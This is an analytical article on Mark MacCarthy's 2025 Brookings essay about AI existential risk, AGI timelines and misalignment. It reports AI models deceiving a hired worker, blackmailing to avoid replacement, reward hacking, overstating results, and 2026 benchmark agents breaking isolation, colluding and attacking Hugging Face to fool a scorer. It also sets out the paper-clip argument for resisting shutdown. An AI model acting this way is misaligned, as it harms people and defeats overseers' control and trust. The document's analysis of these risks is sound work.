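# Mark MacCarthy on whether AI threatens human existence

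## The 2025 essay and the warnings it answers

*Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) is an essay by the technology policy scholar Mark MacCarthy. The Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, published it on July 11, 2025, about two years after two public warnings brought the risk of human extinction from AI into mainstream debate. MacCarthy argues that AI far more capable than today's could threaten human survival, but that nobody is close to building it and policymakers should meanwhile spend most of their effort on more urgent harms.

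MacCarthy came to the subject from philosophy and from Washington policy work. Brookings' profile page *Mark MacCarthy* lists a doctorate in philosophy from Indiana University, a master's degree in economics from Notre Dame, and jobs on both sides of regulation. In government, MacCarthy worked as an economist at the federal workplace safety agency and handled telecommunications and broadcasting for the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. In industry, MacCarthy ran the Washington office of the broadcaster Capital Cities/ABC and oversaw public policy for the payments company Visa and later for the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body. MacCarthy is now a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings, teaches AI ethics and the governance of technology at Georgetown University, and wrote *Regulating Digital Industries* (2023), a book on public oversight of technology companies.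 This is a career spent on rules for particular industries, not on building AI systems, and for its technical claims the essay leans on what AI researchers have written. (Meta, which develops AI models, gives money to Brookings. A note under the essay states that no donation influenced its conclusions.)

### The warnings of 2014 and 2023

People feared that AI might escape human control long before 2023. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking wrote an article about the risk with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two other physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. (MacCarthy names all of them except Wilczek.) They imagined machines that outwit financial markets and human inventors, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that people cannot understand. In the short term, they wrote, the effects of AI depend on who controls it, whereas "the long-term impact depends on whether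 it can be controlled at all".

Tegmark also heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers to humanity as a whole. On March 22, 2023, the institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. The request was narrower than its reputation suggests, because it covered only large, opaque generative models, which a handful of companies make, and left most AI research alone, as Struckman and Kupiec (2023) point out in *Why They're Worried*. The letter's drafters gave much broader reasons for the pause. They asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" and described laboratories racing to build digital minds that even their creators could not understand or reliably control. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed in March, according to Goudarzi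 (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Struckman and Kupiec count more than 50,000 signatories within two months.

The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, issued the other warning on May 30, 2023. In a single sentence, the signers declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They proposed no pause or law and did not explain how extinction might happen. Goudarzi counts more than 350 names, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks used in today's AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build general intelligence, also lists Bill Gates and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. The signers thus included the heads of three laboratories that the March letter had asked to stop, and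 their companies kept building AI.

For a course at MIT, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec asked some of the pause letter's 50,000 signatories why they had signed. They emailed 143 early signatories (the first hundred with public addresses, plus nearly every early signer connected with MIT), received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because he valued the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI is too important to leave to the free market. The robot ethicist Alan Winfield wanted to reach regulators. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter would give companies cover for being cautious.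 James Koppel, a software specialist, did worry most about existential risk, but many of the others had more immediate concerns: mass-produced convincing falsehoods, fraud with cloned voices, people growing attached to chatbots, lost jobs, and companies releasing products that their own engineers could not explain.

Struckman and Kupiec admit that their sample is too small and self-selected to show what share of the signers held each view. It does show that signing the letter did not necessarily mean fearing for human existence. Vardi, who had signed it, told them, "Doomsday is not upon us," without ruling out that it might come, and asked for attention to the clear and present danger. MacCarthy would make a similar argument two years later.

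Other people objected to the warnings as soon as they appeared. Goudarzi quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who responded to the extinction statement by accusing "AI bros" of pointing at a monster to distract everyone from their own practices, such as taking data and wasting energy. A milder reply appeared a day later on the website of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues for institutions that reduce the risks of existing AI, which would prepare them to deal with new risks as people learn more about them. MacCarthy's advice resembles this reply, and he never suggests in the essay that the warnings were a trick.

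### What MacCarthy makes of the warnings

Policymakers tend to dismiss talk of extinction as overblown and speculative, but MacCarthy thinks they need to understand the threat because protective measures will become necessary as developers approach general intelligence. He agrees with the people he calls "alarmists" that the threat exists, but thinks it is less pressing than they claim.

This explains why MacCarthy approves of governments shifting their focus away from existential risk at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, even though he has just said that the risk is real. Their international AI conferences of 2023 and 2024 had concentrated on AI safety. He calls the shift "all to the good", but only for the time being, while resources are shrinking and other problems are more urgent.

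Amodei, who signed the extinction statement, saw the same change of mood. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that by 2025–2026 the opportunities of AI, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions, and calls this unfortunate because the technology does not change with the political mood. But Amodei also criticizes the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 for using language out of religion or science fiction and calling for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. MacCarthy's view of the alarmists is similar, but MacCarthy also claims that there is time to spare, despite what the 2025 essay itself describes as an industry consensus that transformative AI is only years away.

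MacCarthy takes no position on the six-month pause. The essay opens with the letter that asked for it and quotes the fears behind it, but doesn't return to the request. The rest of the essay could support two different answers. If dangerous systems are far off, there is little to pause. But MacCarthy also calls it extremely risky to develop generally intelligent systems before alignment research has made some progress. That seems like a reason to stop at some point, though the essay gives no test for recognising that point.

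The gap is more noticeable now than it was in 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to set up a coordinated framework for slowing risky jumps in capability, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). Both companies said that they had put the brakes on development over safety concerns and had resumed work after adding new safeguards. Axios describes the difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma: a general slowdown would be good for all the companies, but any one of them that stopped by itself could lose ground to its rivals. (Benjamin Kuipers, one of the signatories in Struckman and Kupiec's study, had already put the low odds of a pause down partly to this lack of trust between companies.) Brookings, too, came back to the subject in September 2026, when scholars from across the institution discussed possible regulation in *Is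 the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?*

### The argument, step by step

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of human control over the future. People might survive but live under machines they could no longer overrule. Of the 2023 warnings, the pause letter is about losing control, while the one-sentence statement is about extinction. *General intelligence*, often called AGI, is AI that matches or surpasses human ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence*, in the definition MacCarthy takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is neither, because it can do only one thing. The *alignment problem* is the unsolved problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend.

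MacCarthy does not number the steps of the argument. They run through four sections of the essay, of which the longest, by some way, is about how close general intelligence is. Set out in order, the reasoning goes like this:

1. General intelligence is not close. Developers have made their models better mainly by scaling, which means giving them more training data, more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and more computing power, and MacCarthy thinks that this method is yielding less and less.
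2. Once general intelligence exists, it could quickly become superintelligence. Developers would instruct a generally intelligent model to improve itself. The improved model would be better at making improvements, and so on round the loop, a process known as recursive self-improvement.
3. A superintelligent system with a badly specified goal could be catastrophic. AI systems are tools, in MacCarthy's view, and have no purposes except those that people give them. The trouble is that a system may do what its developers asked for when they wanted something else, and that it may adopt subgoals along the way, such as keeping itself running, because these help it to reach the goal it was given.
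4. Nobody has solved the alignment problem, so developing generally intelligent or superintelligent systems now would be extremely risky.
5. There is still plenty of time to solve it. Resources, however, are limited, and other harms from AI are urgent.
6. Policymakers and researchers should therefore give the bulk of their time and energy to those harms. Research on the misalignment of today's models should continue, both for its own sake and because it might yield clues to the larger problem.

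MacCarthy accepts the standard premises of the case for alarm. He agrees that general intelligence could lead quickly to superintelligence, that a badly chosen goal could cause a catastrophe, and that there is no known way to prevent it. Hawking or Tegmark could have accepted these premises too. MacCarthy argues for patience because he thinks general intelligence is a long way off. Without that claim, the same premises support something much closer to the pause letter.

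MacCarthy's claim that there is "plenty of time" assumes that general intelligence will take longer to build than researchers need to learn how to align it. A long wait for general intelligence is therefore necessary for his conclusion but not sufficient. He argues at length about how long general intelligence will take but does not estimate how long alignment will take. If general intelligence is twenty years away, alignment work that takes ten years can wait a while, but work that takes thirty is already late. If recursive self-improvement then made a generally intelligent system superintelligent within months, researchers would have little chance to correct their mistakes in between, so they would need most of the answer before the process began.

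The essay illustrates the relaxed view with a remark that people attribute to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, that worrying about existential risk is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The analogy conveys how distant the risk seems, but it assumes that the colonists would have time to notice the crowding and respond. MacCarthy grants that a fast jump to superintelligence is possible, which is a reason to doubt that people would have that time with AI.

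The appeal to limited resources is thinner. It is what makes existential risk and present harms compete, since with enough money and staff a government could simply work on both, and MacCarthy gives no figures for what either kind of work costs or receives. Nor does the essay contain a list of the urgent harms. (Five weeks earlier Brookings had published *Do AI systems have moral status?* (2025), with a similar ordering of priorities for the question of AI consciousness, and there the list of present harms includes bias, national security, copyright and disinformation.)

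The competition is less stark than the word "bulk" suggests. A researcher who studies why a current model deceives its users is working on a present harm and, by MacCarthy's own account, perhaps on the distant one as well. MacCarthy wants that research to continue, but disagrees with the alarmists about how much of it there should be, how soon, and whether anyone should slow work on more capable systems while it catches up.

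## How close is general intelligence?

MacCarthy argues for patience on the premise that AI companies are "not very close" to building anything that could threaten people. He admits that most of the industry disagreed in 2025. Joshua Rothman of the *New Yorker* had summed up the industry's expectation that scaling would produce general intelligence "by 2030, or sooner".

MacCarthy turns to a June 2024 essay by the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for the reasoning behind that date. Aschenbrenner expected progress to come from scaling, more efficient algorithms, and "unhobbling" models, which means removing handicaps that stop a model from using abilities it already has. For example, developers let a model reason in writing before it answers, train it on people's ratings of its answers, or build it into a larger software system.

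Efficiency gains are easy to overlook because they need no new hardware. In November 2026 the programmer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's explanation of what it calls compute multipliers. If training a model takes 100 units of computing power, a fourfold multiplier lets the company train the same model with 25, or use all 100 to train one that would otherwise have needed 400. Multipliers also build on one another.

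### The chessboard

If gains compound like this, AI could look unremarkable for years and then change very quickly. MacCarthy illustrates the idea with a story from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, in which someone puts one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The essay puts "over 18 quadrillion" grains on the last square, which is far too few. The *n*th square holds 2^(*n*−1) grains, so the 64th holds 2^63, or about 9.2 quintillion. The whole board holds 2^64 − 1, about 18.4 quintillion. MacCarthy seems to have taken the total for the last square and lost a factor of a thousand on the way. (The slip does the argument no harm.)

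MacCarthy replies that exponential growth in a finite system cannot go on forever. That is true, as the rice example shows. The 55th square of the chessboard would need eighteen quadrillion grains, which at about 25 milligrams each would weigh some 450 million tonnes, roughly the world's rice harvest for a year. The doubling could not go much further, but by then it would already have used up the world's rice. Knowing that a limit exists doesn't tell us whether AI will reach it before or after general intelligence. To settle that, MacCarthy needs evidence that progress was already slowing.

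### The evidence of mid-2025

MacCarthy writes that by the end of 2024 the industry seemed to recognise that more data, parameters and training were bringing smaller and smaller gains. Companies turned to inference-time compute, which lets a model work longer on each question. He thought the resulting gains were smaller than the earlier ones and limited to science, mathematics, logic and coding, where "the answers are clear and knowable in advance".

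Diminishing returns are real, but how much they matter depends on what one measures. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), Dean Ball describes a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in resources adds another "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%. The last step takes ten times the resources of the one before and adds only 0.9 percentage points. But if a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the task about 37% of the time (0.99^100), while a model at 99.9% finishes it about 90% of the time. So a model's gains on short questions can shrink while the length of the tasks it can complete grows quickly.

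MacCarthy's main example of a disappointing model is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025 after its GPT-5 project ran into trouble. GPT-4.5 made up answers about 37% of the time, compared with nearly 60% for the older GPT-4o, and OpenAI's newest reasoning models did worse than their predecessors. Reliability was poor and did not improve with every release, but this is weak evidence of a plateau. GPT-4.5 still made up answers over a third less often than GPT-4o, and one model's problems don't reliably predict how the next will perform.

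In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional body, reported that 76% of the 475 AI researchers it surveyed thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Their reasons were that AI models were weak at long-term planning, continual learning, memory, causal reasoning and dealing with the physical world. But AAAI had asked whether scaling would be enough, not when general intelligence would arrive, so the 76% would include any researcher who thought one more idea was necessary and expected somebody to have it within two years. Aschenbrenner was also relying on more than scaling.

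MacCarthy also cites a study by Apple researchers, who gave models puzzles of increasing size and found that even "reasoning" models failed completely on the harder versions. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks the shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023. In a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen objected that models ran out of room to write down every move, that some of the study's other puzzles had no solution, and that a model could instead write a short program to produce the moves. In April 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was still claiming vindication for Apple's "unfairly maligned" paper. The study does show that models of 2025 could not be trusted to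 carry out a long procedure by writing out each step, but it is less informative about an agent that can write and run a program.

Other critics thought developers were working on the wrong thing altogether. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, because it learns about words and not the world they describe. If they are right, developers have to train on something besides language, which they can do. David Silver of DeepMind and Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, propose data that an agent produces by interacting with its environment. This is a plan for reaching general intelligence, although MacCarthy lists Silver and Sutton among the doubters. How long it takes to get there depends on how well the plan works.

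The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects on different grounds, arguing that general intelligence requires sentience, the capacity to feel, and that language models contain nothing that could register pain, grief or the taste of food. Even if that is correct, it doesn't affect the danger, because MacCarthy defines general intelligence and superintelligence by what a system can do, and a system that feels nothing might still be able to do all of it.

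MacCarthy thinks LeCun's 2024 remark that general intelligence will take "years, maybe decades" is probably the best summary, though the industry would have expected it within years.

### From general intelligence to superintelligence

MacCarthy's second step, recursive self-improvement, is an old idea. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge called this a technological singularity and predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, a deadline that passed in 2023. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), call it a scandal that a dream of the 1990s still shapes the debate. Vinge's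 missed deadline is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it does not show whether recursive self-improvement works.

*AI 2027*, a forecast that attracted wide attention in 2025, gave the idea a timetable. In its scenario, AI agents are "good at many things but great at helping with AI research" by the end of 2025, and each generation speeds up work on the next. In MacCarthy's version, developers reach general intelligence first and then tell the model to improve itself. In *AI 2027* the loop starts earlier, with agents that are only very good at AI research, and it leads to general intelligence. If that is possible, we should ask how close AI is to doing AI research rather than how close it is to general intelligence.

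In July 2025, MacCarthy said there was "not a shred of evidence" that the "glitchy" agents of the day were close to doing AI research "even at the level of a normal human technician".

### AI research by AI, 2025–2026

That sentence is now the most outdated in the essay. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

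Writing code is only part of AI research, so the experiments are more informative. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same task, which is to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing its checks. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average in May 2025, so there was a shred of evidence, at least inside Anthropic, when MacCarthy's essay appeared in July. Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026.

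In another project, Anthropic's agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

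Anthropic also tried to measure research judgment. It took 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher was about to make a mistake, and asked Claude for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's own next step 64% of the time. The choice of moments favored Claude, since the researcher was wrong in every case. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

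OpenAI set itself almost exactly the standard MacCarthy had in mind. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that, much like a technician, carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A follow-up from OpenAI in November described its agents' uneven performance. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

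AI progressed even faster in mathematics. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither humans nor AI had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The same month, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", though it listed some striking results. In May, an OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous 80-year-old problem in discrete geometry, and in July, Anthropic had published two AI-derived results in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI, followed in November. The proof and a report on AI speeding up AI research alarmed many in the industry,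 according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*.

MacCarthy correctly predicted where the newer methods would bring gains, but he was wrong to expect the gains to be small. His essay lists mathematics and coding among the fields where reinforcement learning works. Its explanation needs correcting, however, because the answer does not have to be known in advance. Nobody knew the proof of the Riemann hypothesis beforehand, but a computer could check a proof once somebody had produced one, and many more problems have checkable answers than known ones.

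The length of the tasks that AI can do shows no plateau either. The evaluation group METR measures tasks by how long they take people, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. Anthropic cites about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. This length used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. It can't show how far away general intelligence is, because no task length corresponds to it, and it leaves out whatever benchmarks leave out.

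### What the agents still cannot do

The tasks that benchmarks leave out may be the important ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones. This is close to what MacCarthy said in 2025 about clear answers, and it now comes from people who take recursive self-improvement seriously and expect AI to keep improving quickly.

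In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested good hypotheses on tiny or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and responded to criticism by adding caveats. They also stopped with more than half of the model budget unspent. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Still, a rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly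 all the same failures.

The research group Epoch AI got a similar result with a more objective measure. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. With 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the paper's gains, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both models repeated near-identical runs until chance produced a better score, then overstated how useful and original their methods were. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is "far from automating AI R&D", but add that recent models score far better than they would have a year earlier.

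Marcus thinks the missing judgment matters enormously. In *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog* (2026), he argues that Anthropic had shown only faster coding under human control, and that general intelligence will need new ideas. He credits the progress to symbolic tools and the software around the models rather than to pure scaling, which he thinks has largely stalled. He may well be right, and so may the 76% in the AAAI survey. But that gives little reason to expect a long wait, because developers can add those tools and have already done so.

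Anthropic answers that AI advances mostly by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and rarely through flashes of genius. It says Claude does this kind of scaling and fixing well, and that each researcher can direct far more work than before even if Claude never acquires good research taste.

Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up a project. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole project goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. For example, if AI did 80% of the work instantly, the other 20% would still take as long as before, so the project would go only five times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

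Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, bases its forecast on this kind of friction. Lambert writes that an intelligence explosion requires AI to keep improving itself, each improvement to lead to a bigger one, and the process not to lose efficiency. Lambert expects it to lose a great deal. Agents are good at improving one number at a time, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. Thousands of similar agents will tend to propose similar solutions, and people will keep arguing about who gets the computers. Lambert therefore expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential, but thinks AI could become a substitute for most remote workers along the way, which many people would call general intelligence. This is nearly the reverse of MacCarthy's view, in which general intelligence is far off but superintelligence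 might follow it quickly.

### Forecasts

Forecasts differ widely. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic writes that if the trend in task length holds, AI could be doing tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. It thinks a stall is unlikely but admits that its rising curves may flatten. Lambert expects a few years of lossy self-improvement and no intelligence explosion. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) set out near-term expectations shared by both sides of the argument. They write that AI will probably exhaust existing benchmarks by 2028 but, short of strong general intelligence, will still fail at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029.

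None of these forecasts settles when general intelligence will arrive, and MacCarthy's conclusion that there is plenty of time depends on more than the most likely date. Someone who thinks general intelligence is probably more than a decade away could agree with him that it is probably remote, but still deny that there is plenty of time because they see a one-in-ten chance of an intelligence explosion within three years.

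## Can a tool without aims of its own be dangerous?

In his 2025 Brookings essay, MacCarthy calls AI models "tools, not autonomous beings with their own goals and purposes", and says that users who think a model came up with its purposes by itself are under an illusion. He admits that superintelligent tools that do our bidding sound purely beneficial, but argues that they could be dangerous because of badly described tasks, known as misspecification, and unwanted subgoals.

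### What it means to have no aims

The Brookings essay on moral status, from June 2025, sets out the tool view more fully. It separates general intelligence from consciousness (the capacity for awareness and experience) and from agency (the ability to formulate goals and carry them out). The robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* is conscious and can do many kinds of work, but once people have discarded it, it sits in a junkyard sorting its memories. Today's models are "inert" in the same way, since ChatGPT does nothing until someone asks it something. The essay doesn't rule out conscious computers, because silicon chips might give rise to thought as neurons do, so the tool view doesn't depend on machines being unable to think.

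Surprising behaviour doesn't count as agency either. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat a human opponent with the help of a move no human would have made, but its developers had given it the goal of winning. On this view, a system gets out of control because its developers haven't learned to give it clear enough instructions.

MacCarthy also applies the tool view to legal liability. *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* (2025) argues that a chatbot can't be responsible for anything, because it has no consciousness or independent agency, so the company that provides it must be. If a human adviser would be liable for a piece of advice, the company should be liable when its chatbot gives the same advice. A disclaimer would not be a complete defence, just as a carmaker could not escape liability by announcing that its brakes sometimes fail for unknown reasons.

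But "models do what people tell them to do" covers both the instructions developers write and the training that comes before them. In training, developers reward some results and not others, which makes whatever led to the reward more likely. They can get the rewards wrong even when the written instructions are right.

### The boat, the hired worker and the blackmail test

MacCarthy's first example, about rewards, is an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course rather than for finishing. That scoring rule is enough to explain what the agent did. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

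The second example is about a subgoal. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, researchers tested whether it could get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by hiring a human to solve it. The researchers suggested the website TaskRabbit, where people hire others for odd jobs, and operated the browser for the model, so MacCarthy overstates the model's independence when he writes that they gave it no guidance on how to do this. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, a lie the researchers had not suggested. They had asked it to reason out loud, and it had written that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse.

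MacCarthy's account of the blackmail test needs the most correction. In his version, Anthropic's models sometimes threatened to expose a researcher's affair if the researcher shut the system down before it had finished its tasks. Anthropic's May 2025 system card, the safety document that accompanied the models, describes a test in which Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company. The model could read emails implying that a newer AI would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, and designed the scenario so that it could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values and was more capable. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical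 ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

### From paper clips to conflict

These failures were small. MacCarthy uses a thought experiment from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) to show how the same kind of failure could become catastrophic. Suppose somebody tells a superintelligent system to make paper clips:

1. The system looks for ways to make more of them. Metal, energy and factories all help, so it takes them from other uses.
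2. People notice and want to stop it.
3. A system that has been switched off makes no paper clips, so staying on becomes a subgoal.
4. People are now a threat to the goal as well as competitors for resources. The system fights them, and because it is much smarter, it probably wins.

Simple arithmetic shows why the third step follows. Suppose the system expects to make *N* clips if it keeps running and *n* if it is switched off, and estimates the probability of being switched off at *p*. Preventing this then gains it *p*(*N* − *n*) clips on average. If *N* is a billion, *n* is a million and *p* is only 1%, the gain is 9.99 million clips, so resisting increases the expected total even if it uses up nine million clips' worth of production. The result is the same if we replace the clips with doses of a vaccine. Very different goals make the same subgoals useful, which researchers call *instrumental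 convergence*.

A system can be dangerous if it has a goal, some understanding of the world and the ability to pick actions that serve the goal, even if it doesn't hate anyone, feel anything or choose its own purpose. MacCarthy can therefore hold, without contradiction, that AI is only a tool and that it might kill us.

The argument also assumes that more clips are always better, that the system plans well ahead, that it can resist, and that it gives little weight to people's wish to stop it. If its developers asked for only a hundred clips, *N* − *n* would be small and the system would gain little by resisting. Developers could try to make any of these assumptions false, but nobody knows how to do so reliably for a very capable system, which is MacCarthy's fourth step. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published new evidence for this.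 Every model it tested sometimes cheated to reach an objective, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026).

MacCarthy finds the same concern in the work of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Bengio expects a generally intelligent system to "figure out how to achieve" the goals and rewards it is given, which amounts to forming subgoals of its own. One dangerous subgoal is gaining the ability to understand and control its environment, and a subgoal of survival creates what Bengio calls "the most dangerous scenario".

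If a system values survival only as a means of making paper clips, it should give way to a successor that would make more of them. Opus 4 attempted blackmail even when emails described its successor as more capable and sharing its values. It may not have believed the emails, or it may have been reproducing a pattern from the many stories in which a machine resists being switched off. Either way, the subgoal argument doesn't fully explain the result. During training, models may also pick up a tendency to resist replacement that they don't need for any task.

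### Are today's systems narrow?

MacCarthy thinks that harm from current systems is "limited to particular domains", because the systems are narrow. The boat was narrow, since it could do nothing outside its game, but "narrow" is an odd description of GPT-4 or Claude. In the liability article, published only six weeks later, MacCarthy says that chatbots have the full expressive capabilities of human language, so companies should expect people to ask chatbots about law, medicine and mental health. A model can also fall well short of general intelligence without being narrow, since general intelligence "exists on a continuum", as the legal scholars Jeremy Baum and John Villasenor write in a passage quoted in the moral-status essay.

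The damage in 2025 stayed limited mostly because models weren't very capable and had little access to anything important. Two incidents in July 2026 showed that an agent able to write code and reach the internet can act outside the subject of its task.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to use one particular software flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had succeeded. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the outside world, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and developed ways to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were copies of an internal research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already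 released.

Early reports said the agents were trying to get the test answers. In *Control Failure*, Dillingham wrote that they "were not trying to escape" and broke out because stealing the answer key was more efficient than solving the test. Chatham House gave the same motive and compared the case to Bostrom's paper clip thought experiment.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it. Many of them therefore attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the scorer and how to fool it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted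 their flags and received full marks.

The investigators had an AI label every motive that appeared in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents, in solutions or other agents' records in 89, and in shared infrastructure or credentials in 66. It also found opportunistic exploration in 44 and a wish to help other agents in 21. These numbers are rough because the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, to read most of the material, and they admit that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

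Misspecification explains a good deal of this. The benchmark authors estimate that 30–40% of the programs could not be exploited through the intended flaw, so many agents had an impossible task and looked for another way to pass. But the instructions said explicitly that agents must use only the intended flaw and would fail if they did anything else. Clearer instructions would not have helped, because the agents understood these. None of the reasoning that the investigators examined treated the attack as part of the task, and one agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and went on, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

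The rewards are a more likely source of the behaviour. OpenAI's own investigation found that training may have accidentally reinforced some of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In one training run, for instance, agents developed a habit of looking for weak points in the surrounding system and exploiting them. This is much closer to the boat example than to a badly worded request. It is still misspecification, but a kind that makes a developer's later instructions less reliable.

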